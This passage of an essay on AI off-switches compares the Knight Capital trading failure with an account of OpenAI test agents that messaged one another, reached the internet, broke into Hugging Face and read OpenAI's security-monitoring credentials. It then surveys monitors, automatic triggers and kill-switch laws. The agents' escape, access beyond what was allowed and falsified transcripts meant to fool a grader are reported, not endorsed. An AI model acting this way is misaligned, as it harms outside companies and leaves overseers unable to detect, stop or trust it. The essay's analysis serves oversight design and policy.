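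Technicians then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight should have given its technicians clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They could have disconnected it without understanding the fault, but this would have been disruptive because the system normally handled 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares.

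### Three weeks at OpenAI

Knight's program was too simple to plan anything. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could plan, but the company also had warnings it didn't act on.

The break-in happened during tests of how well the models could attack software. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to use an internal service to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later examined the agents' transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

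The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report, except for the date Hugging Face cut off access, which comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Investigated an alert and advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the internal service | Took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
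| 8 July | Got back onto the internet | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of some of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and blocked the test entirely |

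OpenAI didn't stop the attack on Hugging Face. Activity had already dropped sharply by the morning of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the agents finding little of use. Many agents' runs had also ended by then, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers identified.

The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, and they copied its private code about 44 hours later. Copied code can't be taken back, so OpenAI had to stop the agents within those 44 hours to prevent that harm. The alert that finally led it to stop them came more than eight days after the first break-in.

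The main problem here was interpreting the warnings rather than reacting quickly. If the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June had understood what it meant, they would have had two weeks to prevent the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't realise the significance of the messages between agents. An alert about an attack is also harder to interpret when the agents' task is to attack something.

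On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. Shutting down every copy took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving this family of models, but they found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI and Hugging Face had each seen part of the same incident, but they connected the parts only when OpenAI reported some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, a commercial kill switch can now end an agent, stop it from restarting and cut its network access. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He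 thinks knowing in time which agent to stop is harder than stopping it.

### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Oliver Sourbut groups the obstacles to unplugging a system under six properties. Each property affects a different part of the timing and can arise without any intent on the machine's part.

| Property | Effect on the timing | How it can arise without intent |
|---|---|---|
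| Rapidity | Harm comes sooner | A broker wants its software to trade quickly |
| Imperceptibility | People notice later | Developers can't read a model's dispositions off its weights |
| Robustness | Stopping takes longer | Engineers add redundancy |
| Dependence | People hesitate to stop it | A company lets its manual procedures lapse |
| Defence | Stopping is slower or more dangerous | A data centre has locks and guards to keep out burglars |
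| Expansion | There are more copies to find | People download and share a model's weights |

A system can be very hard to unplug if it has enough of any one property that keeps people from noticing or acting in time. Knight lost $460 million even though little besides its software's speed and its staff's failure to recognise the fault made the software hard to stop.

Developers have commercial reasons to design systems for rapidity, robustness and dependence, because customers pay for speed and reliability, and a seller benefits if they can't manage without its product. Developers have much less reason to want a product that conceals harm, fends off its operator or spreads by itself. An agent that plans ahead might have a reason to do all three, the same one that might lead the coffee robot to disable its switch.

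An agent can also make itself harder to monitor while pursuing another goal. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the program that graded their work, not people. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records, but a person who relied on a falsified transcript would be misled whatever the agent intended.

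### What a stop costs

Dependence, unlike the other five properties, can keep people from using a switch they know would work. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that shutting down an AI model could disrupt critical services that rely on it.

Suppose a chain of pharmacies uses an AI system to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. A manager suspects a fault. In one shop, switching the system off for a day costs £300, because the shop needs an extra pharmacist to check by hand. If the system is faulty, leaving it on for the day does £30,000 worth of harm on average. With p as the probability of a fault, switching it off is worthwhile when

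p × £30,000 > £300,

that is, when p is above 1%. Using the system in 500 shops doesn't change this threshold if the costs and the possible harm both grow 500 times.

The threshold rises if the chain stops employing enough pharmacists to check prescriptions by hand. Each shop then has to close when the system is off, at a cost of, say, £9,000 a day, and the manager should switch it off only if p is above 30%. She will usually need more evidence to be 30% sure of a fault than to be 1% sure, so she waits for more complaints while the system goes on checking prescriptions. Her decision to wait may be reasonable by then. If there was a mistake, it was the chain's earlier decision to stop employing enough pharmacists.

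The calculation so far counts harm to everyone. If the chain pays the whole cost of a stop but only a tenth of the cost of any harm, a manager who considers only the company's money compares £9,000 for a stop with £3,000 for the harm. She will leave the system on even if she is certain it's faulty.

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall that AI companies' incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. People may also object to a shutdown for reasons other than money, such as having come to see a chatbot as a friend.

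OpenAI's response in July is some evidence against Vermeer's view. The company blocked the test, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. But this was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no customer lost a service. Having to withdraw a product that hospitals used would be a harder test of his view.

Incentives don't explain every delay. Knight bore an enormous loss, so its staff had every reason to stop the software. The $12 million it agreed to pay to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013) was small by comparison.

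### Stopping without waiting for a person

If people are too slow, engineers can have the machine stop automatically when some measurement crosses a limit. American stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, which track the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading halts for 15 minutes, and it halts again if the fall reaches 13%. These two limits apply for most of the trading day. If the fall reaches 20%, the exchanges close for the day. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the 7% limit halted trading on four days. Nobody had to decide first whether the fall in prices was justified, and trading resumed after each halt.

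These halts show that an automatic trigger can work quickly and that a large industry can operate with one. It's unclear how much money they saved, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without them. A badly chosen limit can also make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. They closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended them. Many observers thought that traders had hurried to sell before the next halt could prevent them from doing so.

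A trigger would probably have worked well at Knight. On average, the faulty software added nearly $2.5 million of unwanted positions a second, so it would have passed the account's $2 million limit almost at once. Even a $100 million limit would have blocked further orders after about 40 seconds. But Knight hadn't connected the account's limit to anything that could block an order. The SEC notes that one of the firm's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

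Choosing a measurement is harder for an AI agent, because no single number corresponds to a broker's position. OpenAI is expanding its use of programs that scan a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

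Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause, whereas on 27 June the staff let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the incident closely when it made the estimate. A response that took an hour would have been soon enough to protect Hugging Face's code but too late at Knight, where the whole incident lasted 45 minutes.

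A simpler automatic limit is a credential that expires. Jim Sherlock, of the security company ProCircular, recommends this in IT Brew so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". If an agent's login lasts an hour, the agent loses that access within an hour even if nobody has noticed anything wrong. This works only if the agent can't get another login, but OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet.

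### False alarms and practice

A trigger that stops a machine more readily will also stop it more often when nothing is wrong. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests and found that models had broken into real systems in six. A monitor that caught all six but also flagged 1% of the harmless runs would have raised about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for every real one. At half an hour each, staff would need about 700 hours to check them, and after the first few hundred alarms they might well start dismissing the rest without reading them, much as the emails at Knight went unread.

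An automatic stop avoids that problem if stopping causes little disruption. Anthropic, for example, could have repeated the 1,410 tests. In the pharmacies, a trigger that wrongly switched off the system on 1% of days would close each shop nearly four days a year, at a cost of about £33,000. If the shops could still check prescriptions by hand, the same false alarms would cost about £1,100 a year. A manual fallback therefore makes a more sensitive trigger affordable and lets the manager act on weaker evidence when the trigger misses something.

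People need practice to use a fallback quickly. The pharmacies could switch the system off in a few shops for a day every three months, so that pharmacists stayed in practice at checking by hand and managers learned what a stop cost. Companies also need to agree beforehand what to do. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" with a kill switch. Mark Nitzberg worries that people may have to decide before they have all the information, which is another reason to settle as much as possible in advance.

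Rehearsals cost money, which puts a company that holds them at some disadvantage against one that doesn't. They can also go wrong. Knight practised recovering from a disaster one weekend in October 2011, using test data. On the Monday, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system but didn't check whether its other systems could also send wrong orders, and ten months later one of them did.

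## Who holds the switch and who may order its use

Knight's technicians could have disconnected its trading system, but the firm had never clearly told them when to do so. This kind of problem is missing from the switch argument, which refers only to "humans" controlling machines, as if one person could reach the plug, decide to pull it and make sure it stayed within reach. One person normally does all three at a lathe, but with an AI system these tasks may be split among people who work for different companies or for a government.

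### Ability, authority and duty

A person has the ability to stop a system if she can do it with the means at hand. She has the authority to stop it if she is entitled to decide that it should stop and others must carry out her decision. Someone with a duty to keep a stop possible must maintain the means of stopping the system, whether or not anyone ever uses them.

Suppose a travel company offers the train-booking agent to the public. The agent uses a developer's model, and the developer rents the model's servers from a cloud company. A technician at the cloud company can cut the power to those servers. But the rental contract is unlikely to let him do so just because he dislikes what an agent is doing, and nobody has made him responsible for making sure agents can be stopped.

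A government minister with emergency powers may have the authority to order the agent switched off but not know where it runs. The travel company may have promised the railway that it can stop the agent within a minute. If the agent has started a second process that the company's stop button doesn't reach, the company has a duty it can't fulfil and may not realise this.

The developer can have all three over the copies it runs itself. If it also publishes the weights under a licence that forbids fraud, it has the authority to tell a fraudster to stop using his copy, but it can't make him stop.

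When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could shut them out of its own systems but couldn't stop them. OpenAI could stop them but didn't know the intruders were its agents. An official with the authority to order a stop could have done little that week, because neither company could have told her where to send the order.

### Three legal texts in December 2026

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* says the bill follows reports about OpenAI's runaway test, which lawmakers cite in its favour. But the printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so drafting began before the public knew. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term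 ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a possible "kill switch" for the most advanced models, but it doesn't require anyone to build one. Newsom presented the resulting plan, which isn't binding, in Washington on 18 November, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). State legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

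The European Union's AI Act is already law, and its Article 14 requires human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The requirement was due to apply to these uses from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, none of the three texts yet obliges anyone to have an off-switch.

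| | Who must keep a stop possible | Who may order a stop | How anyone checks that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that sell access to very expensive AI systems | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | The department inspects after a company has carried out an order |
| California's recommendations | Developers of advanced models | State officials, in an emergency that the developer fails to contain | Developers demonstrate the stop, and independent organisations test it |
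| EU AI Act | Suppliers of AI systems for high-risk uses | The person whom the customer puts in charge of oversight | The supplier tests the system before selling it |

### What companies would have to be able to do

The House bill would apply to companies that offer outsiders access to an AI system, for example through a website. It would cover a company only if the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year.

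The company would have to "maintain a technical capability" to stop inference (running a trained model to produce outputs). It would also have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, adds the ability to throttle, or slow, a system. In the bill itself, throttling is only one of the measures the Secretary must consider when writing the detailed rules.

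The bill doesn't define a shutdown, but a company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights. This would keep evidence for investigators and let the company restart the model if the order was a mistake, but someone could also steal the weights.

California's plan goes further in some respects. Developers would also have to be able to halt training and disable autonomous agents, and would have to prepare their procedures with cloud providers, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Including cloud providers seems wise because they may be able to cut off a model when its developer can't.

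Whether Article 14 of the EU law applies depends on what a system does, not on what it cost. It covers a cheap program that ranks job applicants but may not cover an expensive research model that a developer tests on its own premises. The supplier must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can, where appropriate, use a stop button or similar procedure to bring it to "a halt in a safe state". This is closer to a controlled (category 1) stop than to an immediate power cut.

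Article 26 requires the customer to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU therefore tries to give people close to the machine both the ability and the authority to stop it. But a customer's stop button normally affects only that customer's use, so a bank that halts its credit-scoring system doesn't halt the same system at another bank.

### When an official could step in

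Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop after determining that an incident had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Sabotaging a shutdown, hiding from a monitor or pursuing a goal that nobody intended would also count, even without such harm. Evidence that a system was about to do one of these things wouldn't be enough.

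California's officials would be able to act earlier. UA.News's *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed.

The House bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. The exception makes sense for experiments like Palisade's, since researchers could hardly study resistance to shutdown if each result might bring in the Department of Homeland Security. But the Hugging Face attack also happened during a test, although a lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they reached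 another company's systems. The drafters should settle this, because otherwise the bill might not cover the incident that its supporters cite.

An official can act on an incident only after learning of it. The House bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. California's experts want to shorten the state's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. Even a 48-hour deadline would have been slightly too long to protect Hugging Face's private code.

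The company therefore has to act first. California's plan gives developers the initial responsibility for containing a problem and reserves the state's power for cases in which they can't or won't. In the EU, customers must suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk. The House bill doesn't oblige a company to use its switch before receiving an order. The bill would have made no difference on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test but decided they didn't need to.

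An order to stop could also be mistaken or meant to punish a company. Under the House bill, the company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to decide. If the Secretary didn't reply, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout, so a mistaken one could last a week before the company got an answer from the department, although the company could also go to a federal appeals court. In California, an order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

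A company that defied a federal order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The maximum is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, but only about a third of the daily revenue of one that earns $20 billion. For the larger company, paying the fine might cost less than obeying. The department could then ask the Attorney General to go to court, which would take time.

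### A stated ability or a tested one

In February 1983, the automatic breakers meant to shut down a reactor at the Salem power station stuck. Before then, the plant's operator could truthfully have told an inspector that it maintained a capability to shut the reactor down. A company could satisfy the wording of the House bill in the same way, with a switch that might not work, because the bill doesn't require anyone to test the switch.

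The Department of Homeland Security would verify a shutdown only after ordering one. It would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. A company without the required capability could be fined up to $2 million a day if this were discovered. The Secretary could perhaps include tests in the detailed rules, but the bill leaves this open.

Newsom's order is more demanding on this point. He wanted recommendations on a switch whose efficacy would be "verified on an ongoing basis" by an independent organisation. CalMatters's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a resulting recommendation that developers show they can shut models down in an emergency. Al Bayan adds that independent testers would periodically check that a model can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

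Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier to test that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including those of Article 14 on human oversight, before selling it. For most uses, the supplier does this testing itself. The Act doesn't require the customer to practise stopping the system after buying it. A procedure that worked in the supplier's laboratory may fail once the customer has connected the system to others.

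The number of tests also matters. A switch that fails one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a hundred attempts, testers need about 300 successes without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A company is unlikely to shut down its whole service 300 times for an inspection, but it could stop a few servers every day and occasionally rehearse a full shutdown to look for faults that affect all the servers at once.

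The testers also need to be independent. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies that hire them. The experts suggest that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. This will take a while to set up, because Newsom's order gives the responsible agency until 1 May 2027 just to publish how organisations can apply for approval.

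### A switch in the wrong hands

Anyone who gains control of an off-switch, for example by obtaining the signing key for Nitzberg's chips, can use or disable it. A criminal could threaten to shut down a model that hospitals rely on, and a hostile government could shut it down during a war. The AI system itself could also gain control of the switch, since OpenAI's agents have already obtained credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool.

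How much a law adds to this risk depends on whether it lets officials stop a model themselves or only order the company to stop it. If the Department of Homeland Security had a button connected to every large AI company, a single break-in could stop them all. Under the House bill, the Secretary would instead send an order, and the company's staff would carry it out with controls the company needs anyway to run its service. A forger could still send a false order, but staff could call the department to check. The call would take a few minutes, which is a reasonable delay unless the harm is very fast.

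Companies can reduce the risk further by requiring more than one person to agree. Suppose each holder of a key to the switch has a 1% chance of losing that key to an intruder during the year and a 5% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these events are independent, the chances are as follows.

| Keys needed for a stop | Intruder can trigger a stop | Too few people reachable for a real stop |
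|---|---|---|
| The only key | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two keys | 2% | 0.25% |
| Both of two keys | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three keys | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring both of two keys makes the switch very hard to misuse but nearly doubles the chance that nobody can use it when it is needed. Requiring any two of three keys is better than a single key on both counts. The advantage shrinks if all three people keep their keys in the same password manager, because one failure could then affect every key. Salem's second breaker added little for much the same reason. Finding two people also takes longer than finding one, so a company might let anyone on duty pause a single agent and require two keys only to stop the whole service.

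### Competition and open models

President Trump objects more to the worry behind an off-switch than to its design. *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (The Korea Times, September 2026) reports that he dismissed fears over AI as a hoax and urged American companies to keep advancing to stay ahead of China. This is hard to reconcile with his assurance that people will "always have something to stop" robots, because someone has to keep the means of stopping them in working order. Michael Vermeer's point about commercial incentives suggests that companies won't always do so unprompted.

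The worry about China would be a stronger objection to a law that slowed development directly. California's experts do recommend a power to do this, by limiting the use of AI to design its own successors. A duty to maintain a switch burdens a large developer comparatively little until somebody uses the switch. Moran accepts that AI should keep advancing, and *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* quotes his reply: "Stewardship means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build."

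Newsom himself rejected a similar duty in 2024, CBS News reports in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. He vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the $100 million threshold in the House bill. Supporters can answer that the threshold spares small companies, and that the bill lets the Secretary revise it every year.

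Published weights are a harder problem. A developer that only publishes a model and doesn't run it for customers would fall outside the House bill as drafted. A developer that also runs the model for customers could obey an order completely without affecting the downloaded copies. The Secretary may consider how a company releases its weights when revising the definitions, but this wouldn't give the developer control over those copies. California's report also acknowledges this difficulty, according to Al Bayan.

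That is not a good reason to exempt the models that developers run themselves, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack. To stop downloaded copies, a government would have to order the owners of the computers running them to shut them down, starting with the cloud companies that have enough hardware for the largest models. Owners in other countries might not have to obey.
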